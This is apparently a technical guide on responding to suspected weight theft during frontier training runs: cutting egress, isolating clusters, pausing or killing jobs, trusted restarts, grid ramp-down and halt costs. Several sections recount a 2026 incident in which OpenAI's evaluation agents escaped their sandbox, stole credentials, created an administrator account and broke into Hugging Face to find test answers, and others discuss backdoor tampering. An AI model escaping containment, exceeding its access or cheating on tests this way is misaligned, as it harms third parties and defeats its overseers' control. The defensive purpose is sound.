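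Suddenly cutting egress during an RL run could make many tasks impossible at once. The team should pause the training, or at least discard attempts made after the cut so the model doesn't learn from them.

The rule blocking outbound connections can be lifted in minutes, but deciding which connections are safe takes much longer. OpenAI denied outbound access to the affected research service on July 20, 2026, and acknowledged the next day that its new controls were slowing research. More than five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that some research workloads were slowly resuming and others still needed upgrades. OpenAI was also rebuilding much of its research security, so a developer that only needs to restore outbound access should recover faster.

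### Closing remote administration and isolating the site

Engineers usually reach a cluster through a virtual private network (VPN), which gives an outside computer access to the company's internal network. Administrators can also reach each server's controller over the management network. An intruder with stolen credentials can use either route to copy data or undo the team's other measures. OpenAI reports that its agents used stolen VPN credentials to get past the network barriers around Hugging Face's source code.

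Closing remote administration also locks out the developer's own staff. Nobody can restart a crashed job from home, and responders cannot read the logs unless someone is on site. A reasonable compromise is to leave one route open, through a freshly installed machine with new accounts for a few named responders. On a rented cluster, the provider's administrators have their own access, which the customer cannot close.

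Responders may also lose access to outside tools. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a later count of about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A developer that may have to isolate a cluster should have such a model ready inside it.

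Isolating the whole site means disconnecting its internet lines, its private lines to offices and cloud services, and its links to other sites, including sites taking part in the same training run. Cutting the links to other sites also prevents a thief from moving the weights to a less protected site and sending them out from there. Staff in the building can unplug the lines in minutes if they know which ones to pull.

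A run that spans several sites will usually stop when it loses those links. In the standard method, the sites combine their adjustments after every step. Each site has to send about 4 TB per step, at 2 bytes for each of the example model's 2 trillion parameters. If a step takes 30 seconds, the link must carry about 1 terabit per second. A cap of a few megabits per second would therefore stop such a run, just as disconnecting the link would.

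Exempting the link from the cap would be risky, because every half minute it carries as much data as a full copy of the weights, and that traffic could easily hide a theft. Some training methods combine results less often and can tolerate a short interruption, but the sites' versions of the model diverge in the meantime. A site that holds all the weights could also continue training alone, though more slowly and probably with different settings.

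On a rented cluster, the customer can usually change its own firewall rules and accounts, but only the provider can disconnect physical lines or equipment that several customers share. Anthropic requires outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs and protection against insiders, but its published list of controls does not mention disconnecting a site on request. A developer should agree on a disconnection procedure with its provider in advance, including how the provider will verify a request, because an intruder could also call and ask for a disconnection.

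### How OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the July 2026 intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion is a useful example because the companies at both ends have described how they contained it. The intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, which were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and did not steal frontier model weights. But they escaped from a service that OpenAI also used for training, and OpenAI tried a narrow fix before it cut the service off.

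OpenAI made a narrow fix before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 5, its responders found that agents had taken over the package mirror. The responders took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. A rebuilt mirror was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after they had opened the incident. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the mirror failed, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents could still use the mirror, which had other flaws and access to the internet.

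The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion ends on July 13. Hugging Face's own account, published on July 16, gives no clock times. By then it had closed the vulnerabilities that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, begun replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters. Hugging Face does not mention a general internet cut-off, which would have been hard for a public platform to impose without shutting out its users. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

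OpenAI's broader containment began with an alert on July 19. The times below come from OpenAI's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity linked to the package mirror |
| July 19, 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords |
| July 19, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
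| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |
| July 20, time not given | Responders deny outbound traffic from the affected service and block its access to the mirror |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down the known workloads of the main model family involved and locked down its weights |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family |

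Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, during which the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters. Outbound traffic was cut off between 12 and 36 hours after the alert. A thief who started sending the uncompressed 4 TB at 1 Gbit/s at the time of the alert would have finished before then. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts from its model monitoring to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

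These are the companies' own accounts of how they responded, although OpenAI had CrowdStrike validate its key findings. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some earlier signals. On June 27, its on-call staff looked into suspicious activity from the same evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### What a cut leaves open

A default-deny rule on the main gateway may not affect the management network, which often has its own outside connection so administrators can repair servers when the main network is down. The team has to find and close that connection separately.

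Cloud services have a control plane, the system through which customers create machines, change firewall rules and manage storage. An intruder with the right credentials can use it to open a new route out. On July 19, OpenAI's agents created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines, and may have exposed part of the research service. Responders then blocked the creation of more. An intruder could also copy a stored checkpoint to another customer's account over the provider's network, bypassing the cluster's gateway. The team should therefore restrict the cloud accounts at the same time as the network, and ask the provider for its records of recent copies and changes.

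Someone in the building can carry the weights out on a drive. Anthropic lists stolen devices and coerced employees among possible attacks. If the site is isolated, more people will need to work there in person, so the team should control who can enter the server rooms and check for missing drives. An insider may be on the response team, which is a reason to require two people for any access to the weights, even in an emergency.

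Cutting the connections also has no effect on copies elsewhere, such as backups and evaluation copies, which an intruder might reach by another route. OpenAI found the last checkpoint in its timeline six days after locking down the rest. The thief may also have stored copies on outside services to collect later. The team can ask the service to preserve the files as evidence and then remove them, as OpenAI arranged for files that its agents had left in an outside account. The service's access logs may show whether anyone has already downloaded the files.

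### Testing that the cut works

The team should test the cut as soon as it is in place by trying to send a harmless file from each kind of machine in the cluster to an outside server that the team controls. They should try ordinary web traffic first, then less obvious routes such as name lookups, the package mirror, cloud storage and the management network. It also helps to start a long transfer before the cut and check that it stops, because some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections. Someone outside should try to log in with a revoked credential, and someone with a cloud account should try to create a new public address.

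If several layers of controls are in place, the team should test each one separately. OpenAI, for example, now restricts high-risk workloads at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. If only one of two layers is working, it will still block an ordinary test connection, and the team will not notice that the other is broken.

These tests cover only the routes that someone thought to try. The three failed attempts on July 6 did not reveal the route that agents used two days later. The team should therefore also measure the total traffic leaving the site and account for all of it. An unexplained 1 Mbit/s is easy to overlook on a busy gateway, but it is enough to move the sixteenfold-compressed copy out in 23 days. The measurements should come from equipment that the intruder cannot control. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, among other secrets,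 and a team in that position cannot fully trust the tool's reports.

A way of cutting the cluster's connections that works today may fail next week, because staff keep changing the systems around it. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from unrelated changes that combine badly. It is adding automated probes and using its own models to regularly attack its research environments. A developer can also rehearse the cut during planned maintenance, when it is much less disruptive to discover that a pretraining job depends on an outside login server.

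## Letting the job run, pausing it or killing it

While some responders cut the cluster's connections, others must decide what to do with the training job. They can let it run, suspend it with the weights still in GPU memory, save a checkpoint and stop, kill the job at once, or power the machines off. None of these options protects the checkpoints already on storage, which are the easiest target for the thief. Halting the job may still be worthwhile, depending on what the intruder can reach and how far training has progressed.

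### The five treatments compared

At every step of a large run, each GPU calculates adjustments from its share of the data, exchanges them with the other GPUs and updates its slice of the weights. No GPU can finish the exchange until all the others have joined it, so one missing machine can stall thousands.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes large training runs at Meta. A step takes about 20 seconds, and the job saves its state every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. Killing the job at a random moment would lose about 17 minutes of progress on average. A conventional job on 100,000 GPUs then needs up to 10 minutes to restart. At that scale Meta expects a fault to interrupt training every 18 minutes, so engineers already have well-tested software for stopping and resuming.

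The table uses Meta's figures. It leaves out the restart and the time the cluster stands idle.

| Treatment | Takes effect in | Progress lost | Weights in GPU memory | Evidence in the machines' memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run | No change | None | Stay, and keep improving | Stays until a program overwrites it or a machine reboots |
| Suspend in place | Seconds, if the program has a pause built in | None, if the job survives | Stay | Best preserved |
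| Save and stop | Minutes | One step at most | Gone, but storage holds a new copy | Lost for the job, kept for other programs |
| Kill at once | Seconds | 17 minutes on average, 33 at most | Gone | Lost for the job, kept for other programs |
| Power off | Seconds to minutes | Same as a kill | Gone | All lost |

### Letting the job run

Letting the job run makes sense when the suspicion is weak or when the team can keep new checkpoints away from the intruder. If the team later finds that the intruder tampered with the model, it will have to discard the work done since, but pausing the job would have left the cluster idle for that time anyway.

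The team should still stop the automatic deletion of old checkpoints, because one of them may be the last copy from before the intrusion. It should also prevent repair software from rebooting suspect machines, since a reboot wipes their memory. On Meta's clusters, rebooting is the usual fix for a kernel fault.

Some training systems let the team remove only the suspect machines. Salpekar and colleagues built a system that keeps 10 to 20 replicas of the model, each spread over thousands of GPUs. When a machine fails, its replica drops out and the others continue. Responders could treat a suspect machine as a failed one and keep it switched on for examination. Losing one replica slows training by 5% to 10% until a replacement joins, and each failure stalls the run for about 3 minutes instead of 10.

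This design also creates a way to steal the weights. A replica that rejoins the run fetches the current state from a healthy one over HTTP. An intruder who could pose as a recovering machine might collect the weights the same way, so the team should check which machines are allowed to request the state.

### Suspending the job with its memory intact

The most reliable pause is one the developer has built into the training program. At the end of each step, every process checks a shared flag and waits if someone has set it. The weights and optimizer state stay in GPU memory, and training can continue from the same point.

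Without such a feature, an attempt to pause the job can crash it. Many developers build their training programs on the PyTorch framework. According to *Flight Recorder*, PyTorch's guide to failures, a watchdog in each process times every exchange between GPUs and raises an error if one takes too long, by default 10 minutes. The process then shuts down unless the developer has chosen otherwise (PyTorch, 2025). If responders freeze 50 suspect machines and leave the rest running, the other machines begin the next exchange, wait for the missing 50, and after 10 minutes their watchdogs end the job. All progress since the last checkpoint is lost, along with whatever was in the job's memory. Meta's fault-tolerant system waits only 60 seconds before it treats a GPU as failed.

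Freezing every process also stops the watchdogs, but their clock keeps running, so they may end the job as soon as it resumes. PyTorch's *torch nccl environment variables* describes a second monitor that ends the process if the watchdog itself stops responding. Developers normally set the time limits for both when they launch a job, so before the run begins they need to plan for a long pause.

General-purpose tools for freezing GPU programs are not yet ready for this task. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documents functions that can lock a running process, so that it sends no new commands to the GPU, and then copy its GPU memory into the server's main memory and release the GPU. Locking alone leaves the weights in GPU memory. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combined these functions with a tool that freezes the rest of the program. A full snapshot of an 8-billion-parameter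 model in training, using 54 GB of one GPU's memory, took 77 seconds. With a much smaller model, the time rose from 13 seconds on one GPU to 55 seconds on four in the same server.

Their tool worked only within a single server, because NVIDIA's utility did not yet support the library that connects GPUs across machines. In 2026 NVIDIA still listed multi-machine snapshots as planned for a future release. Developers at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) described a way to keep the fast connections between machines alive through a freeze, which would remove one of the obstacles. For now, a team cannot count on being able to freeze a frontier run unless it was designed for that.

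A successful pause gives investigators the best chance of learning what the intruder did. The memory of a compromised machine may hold the intruder's tools and encryption keys. The keys could let the team read traffic it recorded earlier. If the tools include a compression program, it would show how much the thief has shrunk the weights, which the team would otherwise have to guess.

Copying the memory of every server would take too long, so investigators have to choose the machines with the clearest signs of intrusion. A copy of GPU memory contains part of the weights, so it needs the same protection as a checkpoint. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security incidents* (2026) recommend that investigators record all their actions and track who has handled the evidence.

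PyTorch also keeps a record of each process's recent exchanges with other processes, including their type and size and the code that started them. Engineers can save this record to storage on demand. If an intruder added an exchange to the training program to gather the weights on one machine, it would probably appear in the record. The record would not show whether an intruder had read the weights directly from memory.

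Pausing the job does not protect the weights in memory, because an intruder with administrator rights can still read them. It also stops the slices of the model from changing every 20 seconds, which probably helps the thief only a little, since the model changes very slightly from one step to the next.

### Saving, killing and powering off

To save a checkpoint, each process writes its own slice of the state. The example model's 28 TB checkpoint would take about 5 minutes to write to storage that accepts 100 gigabytes per second. *FFTrainer* (2025) identifies the storage network as a common bottleneck because it is often slower than the network used for training.

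Many systems save in two stages to avoid holding up the job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an RL setup that first writes to fast disks inside the servers, in about 30 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, then copies the files to shared storage in the background. When responders see that a save has finished, they should check whether the files have reached shared storage. Killing the job and wiping the machines before then may destroy the only complete copy. If the machines are left alone, slices of the weights stay on their local disks, which responders may forget to secure.

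Killing the job is simpler. The scheduler ends every process, and the system frees the GPU memory within seconds. The team first has to turn off automatic restarts, or the scheduler may start the job again a few minutes later. The servers and their operating systems keep running, which preserves any evidence outside the job's own processes but also leaves the intruder's access in place. In RL training, the inference servers hold complete copies of the weights in memory, and the team must stop those servers separately if they are not part of the job.

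Powering the machines off erases their memory, which the Australian Signals Directorate warns could destroy data that investigators need. Local disks keep their contents, including any checkpoint slices and malicious software. A server that has been shut down may not stay off. Its management controller draws standby power as long as the rack has electricity, so an intruder on the management network could use it to switch the server back on.

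Powering the machines off completely is reasonable if the intruder controls them so thoroughly that the team cannot trust a command to stop the job. In most other cases, killing the job and isolating the machines removes the weights from GPU memory just as well and preserves more evidence.

### What a halt protects

A thief can read a checkpoint without the training job, because storage servers answer requests from any account with permission, even when the GPUs are idle. If a thief is copying 4 TB from storage at 1 Gbit/s, the copy takes 8.9 hours, and killing the job does not slow it.

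Stopping the job can even help a thief who is copying checkpoints slowly from storage. The RL setup in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* saves a checkpoint every 5 to 10 minutes and keeps only the last three, so each one is deleted after 15 to 30 minutes, long before a slow copy would finish. Once the job stops, no new saves replace the old ones, and the last three checkpoints stay in place until someone secures them.

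A halt stops the job from producing newer weights, but how much this protects depends on how long the halt lasts. On day 10 of a 90-day run, one more day adds a tenth to the training the model has had, but a copy at this stage is nearly useless anyway. On day 80, one more day adds only about 1%, and the checkpoint already on storage has had 89% of the planned training. A one-day halt doesn't deny the thief much in either case. A three-week halt late in the run makes a large difference, because if the job keeps running, a thief who still has access on day 69 can take the finished model on day 90.

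Some phases of training improve a model faster than others. Many developers sharply reduce the size of the weight updates at the end of pretraining, which can improve the model considerably in a short time. RL training may also add valuable skills quickly. If the run is about to enter such a phase, even a short halt can keep the intruder from getting a more capable model. The team could instead keep training and store new checkpoints where the intruder cannot read them, but it would need to be confident about what the intruder can reach.

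Removing the copy of the weights in GPU memory matters most when storage is secure but the training machines are not. If the team has closed the checkpoint store but the intruder still has administrator rights on hundreds of servers, the memory of those servers may be the only place left to steal the weights from. Late in the run, those weights are nearly the finished model, so killing the job is worth the lost half hour. Early in the run, the weights have little value, and the team can give more consideration to the evidence that suspending the job would preserve.

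The strongest reason to halt may be the risk of tampering. An intruder who can write to the job's memory, code or data could damage the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger activates. Any later training builds on the altered model, though it may also weaken the change. If the tampering happens late in the run, less training remains to weaken it, and staff have less time to notice it before release. A halt prevents further changes to the live job but not to stored files, so the team also has to make existing checkpoints read-only.

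If the intruder is the model being trained, stopping the run and its inference servers also stops the intruder. But this does not remove accounts the model has already created, such as the administrator account that OpenAI's responders still had to delete in July 2026.

### Saving before stopping

Saving the weights before stopping the job means the team loses almost no work, but it also puts a fresh, complete copy on storage that the intruder may be reading. Automatic copying can then spread that copy to backup sites and evaluation servers. If the job keeps running, it saves another copy every 33 minutes.

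The harm from an emergency save depends on what the thief could already reach. A thief who can read the previous checkpoint gains at most 33 minutes of extra training from the new one, which is worth little. The new copy does real harm if the team has locked the old checkpoints and the save goes to a default location that nobody has secured. The save can also do harm if the cluster keeps only three checkpoints, because it then deletes the oldest, which could be the only one from before the intrusion.

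A safer order is:

1. Turn off automatic deletion, copying and restarts.
2. Revoke all read access to checkpoint storage and end open sessions, leaving the job an account that can only write.
3. Pause the job if the program supports it. If not, let it run for the few minutes the next steps take.
4. Copy the memory of the most suspicious machines and write out the record of recent exchanges.
5. Save the checkpoint to new storage that no existing account can read.
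6. Record the checkpoint's hashes, short fingerprints calculated from its files, on a clean machine outside the cluster.
7. Stop the job and reduce the power gradually.

If the team cannot quickly secure a place to store the new checkpoint, it should skip the save and kill the job. On Meta's schedule, this loses at most 33 minutes of training. A job that saves once a day could lose up to a day of training, which makes killing it a harder choice, but a developer can avoid that problem by saving more often.

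### Reducing the power gradually

A halt can also affect the electricity grid, where supply must match demand at every moment but generators need time to adjust. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts (MW) while computing and 7 MW while the GPUs exchange data. A large cluster's power draw can fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, whereas a fast gas turbine may adjust by only 10 to 20 MW per minute.

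Newer sites are much larger. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts training campuses at 300 MW and above, with load changes of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when jobs start, save checkpoints or recover from a fault. If a halt removes 80% of a 300 MW load, the grid suddenly has 240 MW more power than it needs. A turbine that adjusts by 20 MW per minute would take 12 minutes to compensate, and 24 such turbines together would take 30 seconds.

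If demand changes faster than generators can follow, voltage and frequency move outside their safe ranges, which can damage equipment or cause protective devices to disconnect it. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line caused data centres in Northern Virginia drawing 1.5 gigawatts (GW) to disconnect at once, and grid operators had to act to prevent widespread outages. Jensen and colleagues also cite an estimate by the Texas grid operator that losing 2.0 to 2.6 GW of data centre load at once could destabilise the state's grid. Halting one 300 MW cluster would remove much less load than in either case. The danger is greater on a weak part of the grid, at a site that runs on a few generators of its own, or if a developer stops several large sites together.

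Training already causes large swings in power draw every few seconds, so a site that handles them safely has some of the equipment it needs for a halt. But a halt lasts much longer than a normal dip, and equipment built to bridge a few seconds may not be enough. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) study a different danger, in which the swings repeat at a rhythm that makes parts of the grid oscillate, whereas a single halt does not repeat.

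A controlled ramp-down starts from a limit, agreed with the electricity company, on how fast the site's power use can change. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes a rule that limits the change per second to a fixed share of the site's contracted capacity. If every rack of servers keeps to the same share of its own rated power, the whole cluster complies. At 1% per second, an 80% reduction takes 80 seconds.

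Stopping the machines in groups may not achieve this. In an ordinary synchronous job, the remaining GPUs cannot complete the next exchange, so their power use falls too. The team needs one of three methods to keep the reduction gradual:

- **Lower power limits.** Operators reduce the maximum power of every GPU in small steps while the job continues at a slower pace, then stop it.
- **Dummy work.** A program keeps the GPUs busy after the job ends and gradually does less. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that can draw up to 800 watts per GPU to fill the dips during training, and reports that it removed the swings on a large cluster.
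- **Batteries.** They charge when the servers' demand falls, so the grid sees a slower decline. In a test with a single 10-kilowatt rack, the hardware that Jensen and colleagues designed spread a sudden 80% drop over tens of seconds.

An intruder complicates the first two methods because both run on software that the intruder may control. Dummy work also means leaving programs running on compromised machines. Batteries in the racks avoid these problems and still work if someone cuts the power to the servers. Jensen and colleagues have an interest in their own design, but they are right to object that if the software fails, nothing else protects the grid from swings in the servers' power draw.

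Cooling systems also need time to adjust. Pumps and chillers sized for hundreds of megawatts of heat can overcool the water when that heat suddenly drops. Chillers may then shut down automatically, and moisture can condense on cold pipes. Operators should reduce the cooling in steps after the computing load falls, and keep pumps running until the hardware has cooled. None of this should delay the response by more than a few minutes.

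### Restarting from a checkpoint the team can trust

Theft alone does not damage the model. If the storage logs show that the intruder could read checkpoints but not change them, and that nobody touched the job's code or data, the team can resume from the latest checkpoint. If the intruder had write permission, the team should go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the training done since then.

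Such a checkpoint may no longer exist, because three checkpoints at 33-minute intervals cover less than two hours, and Kutscher's median time to discover espionage is longer than the whole example run. A developer can prepare by archiving one checkpoint a week on storage that the cluster cannot alter, which takes 364 TB for a 13-week run of the example model. Each archived copy is another target, so the developer should encrypt it and keep the key away from the cluster.

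The team can check whether an archived checkpoint has changed by comparing its files' hashes with those recorded when the job saved it. Any change to a file changes its hash. This check works only if the intruder could not edit the recorded hashes, and a match proves only that the files have not changed since the hashes were recorded. If the intruder had already altered the weights in GPU memory, the job would have saved the altered weights, and their hashes would match the record.

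The team should check the machines just as carefully. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tell responders to collect all the evidence before removing the intruder, then rebuild affected systems, often from trusted master copies ("gold" sources). They also call for rebuilding hardware if the intruder used a rootkit, malicious software that hides deep in the system. Before restarting, the team should check the training code and its settings against reviewed versions, and the dataset against hashes from before the intrusion. It also has to check the saved position in the dataset, because a small change there could make the job skip or repeat data. For RL training, it should examine the programs that score the model's attempts, since altered scores would teach the model different behaviour without any change to the dataset.

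Repeating part of the training is a stronger test. The team can start from an older checkpoint, run the same steps on clean machines and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the two match, nobody altered the weights between the older checkpoint and the next one. The test would not reveal poisoned data or malicious code used in both runs. Stoyanov and colleagues note that some training programs, such as Megatron-LM, are meant to produce identical results when run twice on the same hardware and software. Salpekar and colleagues use a similar method on single servers to find machines that make silent calculation errors, but they have to turn off some optimisations to get identical results. RL training that uses live websites or other changing tools cannot be repeated exactly, and repeating any whole run would take as much compute as the original.

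Testing the model's behaviour catches only crude damage. In one accidental case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers traced the error to a faulty server, but such investigations took from several hours to several days. Someone planting a backdoor would make much smaller changes, chosen to leave ordinary test scores unaffected, so normal scores after a restart cannot show that the model hasn't been tampered with.

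The restart is quick compared with these checks. At Meta, reconnecting 98,000 GPUs took about 200 seconds of the 10-minute total. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that an ordinary restart of an RL job takes more than 5 minutes and loses unfinished attempts unless the system preserves them. The team should save the first new checkpoint to the secured storage and record its hashes outside the cluster, so it has a trusted copy to return to if the intruder comes back.

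## What it costs to halt a frontier training run

Halting a training run costs a developer money because the cluster sits idle and the finished model reaches customers later. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, stopping the job and restarting it straight away costs roughly $190,000, while leaving the cluster idle for two weeks costs $84 million. The cost therefore depends far more on how long the halt lasts than on how the team stops the job.

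### The cost as a sum

The cost of a halt is:

cost = GPUs × price per GPU-hour × (halt + lost work + restart + rollback) + delay × value of a day

| Term | Meaning | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Hours in which the GPUs do no training | How long the investigation and repairs take |
| Lost work | Hours of training since the last checkpoint, which the job has to repeat | How often the job saves and how the team stops it |
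| Restart | Hours from the decision to resume until the job is training again | The size of the cluster and its software |
| Rollback | Further hours of training that the team discards by going back to an older checkpoint | Whether the intruder could have altered the model |
| Delay | Days by which the finished product slips | The four terms above, minus any slack in the schedule |

The value of a day is the profit the developer loses for each day the product is late. It is much harder to estimate than the price of computing, and it could be close to zero or larger than all the other costs combined. The price per GPU-hour should be what the computing costs to buy or rent. If a developer prices its GPUs by the profit the model will bring in and then adds the cost of the delay, it counts the same loss twice.

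### A worked example

Suppose a run uses 100,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports a run of this size, in which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas. The assumed price is close to what specialised cloud companies charged for an NVIDIA H100 in 2025. Newer chips cost more, and a developer that owns its cluster may pay less. The figures in the table below are proportional to this price, so they would all double at $5.

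The cluster costs $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. A 90-day run costs $540 million.

| What happens | Cluster time | Computing cost | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job loses 15 minutes of work and takes 30 minutes to restart | 45 minutes | $190,000 | 0.03% |
| The same, after a 4-hour halt over a false alarm | 4.75 hours | $1.2 million | 0.2% |
| The team rolls back 10 days | 10 days | $60 million | 11% |
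| The cluster stands idle for 14 days | 14 days | $84 million | 16% |
| A 14-day halt and a 10-day rollback | 24 days | $144 million | 27% |

A developer whose alarms are reasonably accurate can afford to halt for a few hours whenever one goes off. The alarm in the earlier example goes off on 1% of days without a theft, or about once in a 90-day run. If each false alarm leads to a 4-hour halt, the halts cost about $1.1 million per run on average.

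Suspending the job in place avoids the lost work and the restart, which saves at most $190,000 here. It also preserves the contents of the machines' memory. If that evidence shortens the investigation by one day, the developer saves $6 million.

Rollback is the other cost that can reach tens of millions of dollars. If the intruder could have altered the model, the cost depends on how old the last trustworthy copy is. A team that archives weekly and discovers the tampering quickly has to repeat at most about a week of training, or $42 million. Without an archive, it may have to restart the run from the beginning.

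The delay term is a guess. Assuming a new model would earn $5 million in profit a day, a 14-day delay costs another $70 million and a 24-day delay another $120 million. These figures treat the profit as lost for good, which is right if a successor replaces the model on a fixed date. If the successor is delayed by the same amount, the developer earns much of that money later. A mid-run halt may also delay the release by less than the length of the halt, for example if the release was already waiting for a safety test.

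### Whether idle GPUs are a real loss

The developer has already committed most of the $6 million a day. It has bought the chips or signed a contract for them, and it pays for them whether or not they are running. A halt saves little more than electricity. Jensen and colleagues' figure of 35 MW for 50,000 GPUs comes to 700 watts each. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, switching off all 100,000 GPUs would save about $168,000 a day, or 3% of the $6 million.

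A halt loses the work the GPUs would have done, so the loss is smaller if they can do other useful work. If that work recovers half the value of the GPU time, a 14-day halt costs $42 million in computing instead of $84 million. A developer short of computing power may have experiments waiting that are worth nearly as much to it as the halted run.

OpenAI kept part of its capacity in use when it slowed its training in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the company's largest planned RL run was on hold, and that safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the newly secured systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. Neither source gives the share of capacity that stayed in use.

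A developer that suspects theft would probably recover less of the halted run's computing time than OpenAI could. OpenAI was worried about what its models might do, so it could give the same machines a less dangerous task. If an intruder may control the machines, any new job on them exposes its code and weights. A cluster cut off from outside networks can't serve customers. A suspended job still occupies the GPUs' memory, and new work would overwrite evidence that investigators may want.

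During the halt, the team can use the idle GPUs to repeat part of the training as a check for tampering, once it has rebuilt the machines involved. Repeating one day of the example run takes $6 million worth of computing, but the check adds little to the bill if the cluster would otherwise be idle. The team can also return machines to service in groups as it clears them, which reduces the idle cost before the main run resumes.

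### How often large runs stop anyway

Hardware faults often stop large training runs, so developers already bear the cost of many short halts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training the company's largest model, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 amount to about one unexpected stop every three hours, and Meta traced most of them to hardware. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest.

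Published results from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are similar or better. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a run that recovered from faults more than 100 times over several weeks. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a later system that finds and replaces faulty machines faster.

| Run | GPUs | Length | Share of time spent on productive training |
|---|---|---|---|
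| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, MegaScale (2024) | Over 10,000 | Several weeks | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, later system (2025) | 9,600 | Three months | 97% |

Companies may count productive time differently, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of them means little. The developers also chose which runs to publish.

Larger clusters stop more often because they have more parts that can fail. If faults rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, Llama 3's rate implies one every 30 minutes on a cluster of 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes at that size. With a conventional 10-minute restart after each fault, the job would train for 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. They report that their fault-tolerant system raises that share to 80%.

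Even if 97% of its time is productive, the example run loses 2.7 of its 90 days, or about $16 million. At 90%, it loses $54 million. One extra stop and restart for security reasons adds $190,000, about 1% of the $16 million. Training staff routinely lose that much, so the cost is a weak reason to hesitate over an hour's halt.

We can learn little about long halts from these statistics. After a hardware fault, software can replace the broken machine and resume training within minutes, because the cause is known and the repair is standard. People have to decide when the cluster is safe again after a suspected intrusion, and they may need days to find out what happened.

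### The training pauses of 2026

Until 2026 there was hardly any public evidence of how long it takes to decide to halt a training run. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training, though neither did so because it suspected a theft of weights.

| Developer | What stopped or waited | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face intrusion and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
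| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28; start not published | The same |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model gained internet access |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Security and alignment concerns after its models' break-ins |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Prevention, without an incident |

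Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. The two-week pause in RL training gave staff time to harden the research systems and extend their monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 but, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, did not answer questions about when it had begun.

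OpenAI paused training partly because of the intrusion and partly because it had found that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. It wanted stronger safeguards before training such models further. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face specifically, although the intrusion had made them more urgent.

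The disruption lasted longer than "two weeks" suggests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted its large RL run on August 28, after meeting new security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. The restart came 39 days after responders cut off the affected research service. A response team should expect the same pattern, with some work resuming within days and the most sensitive run among the last to return.

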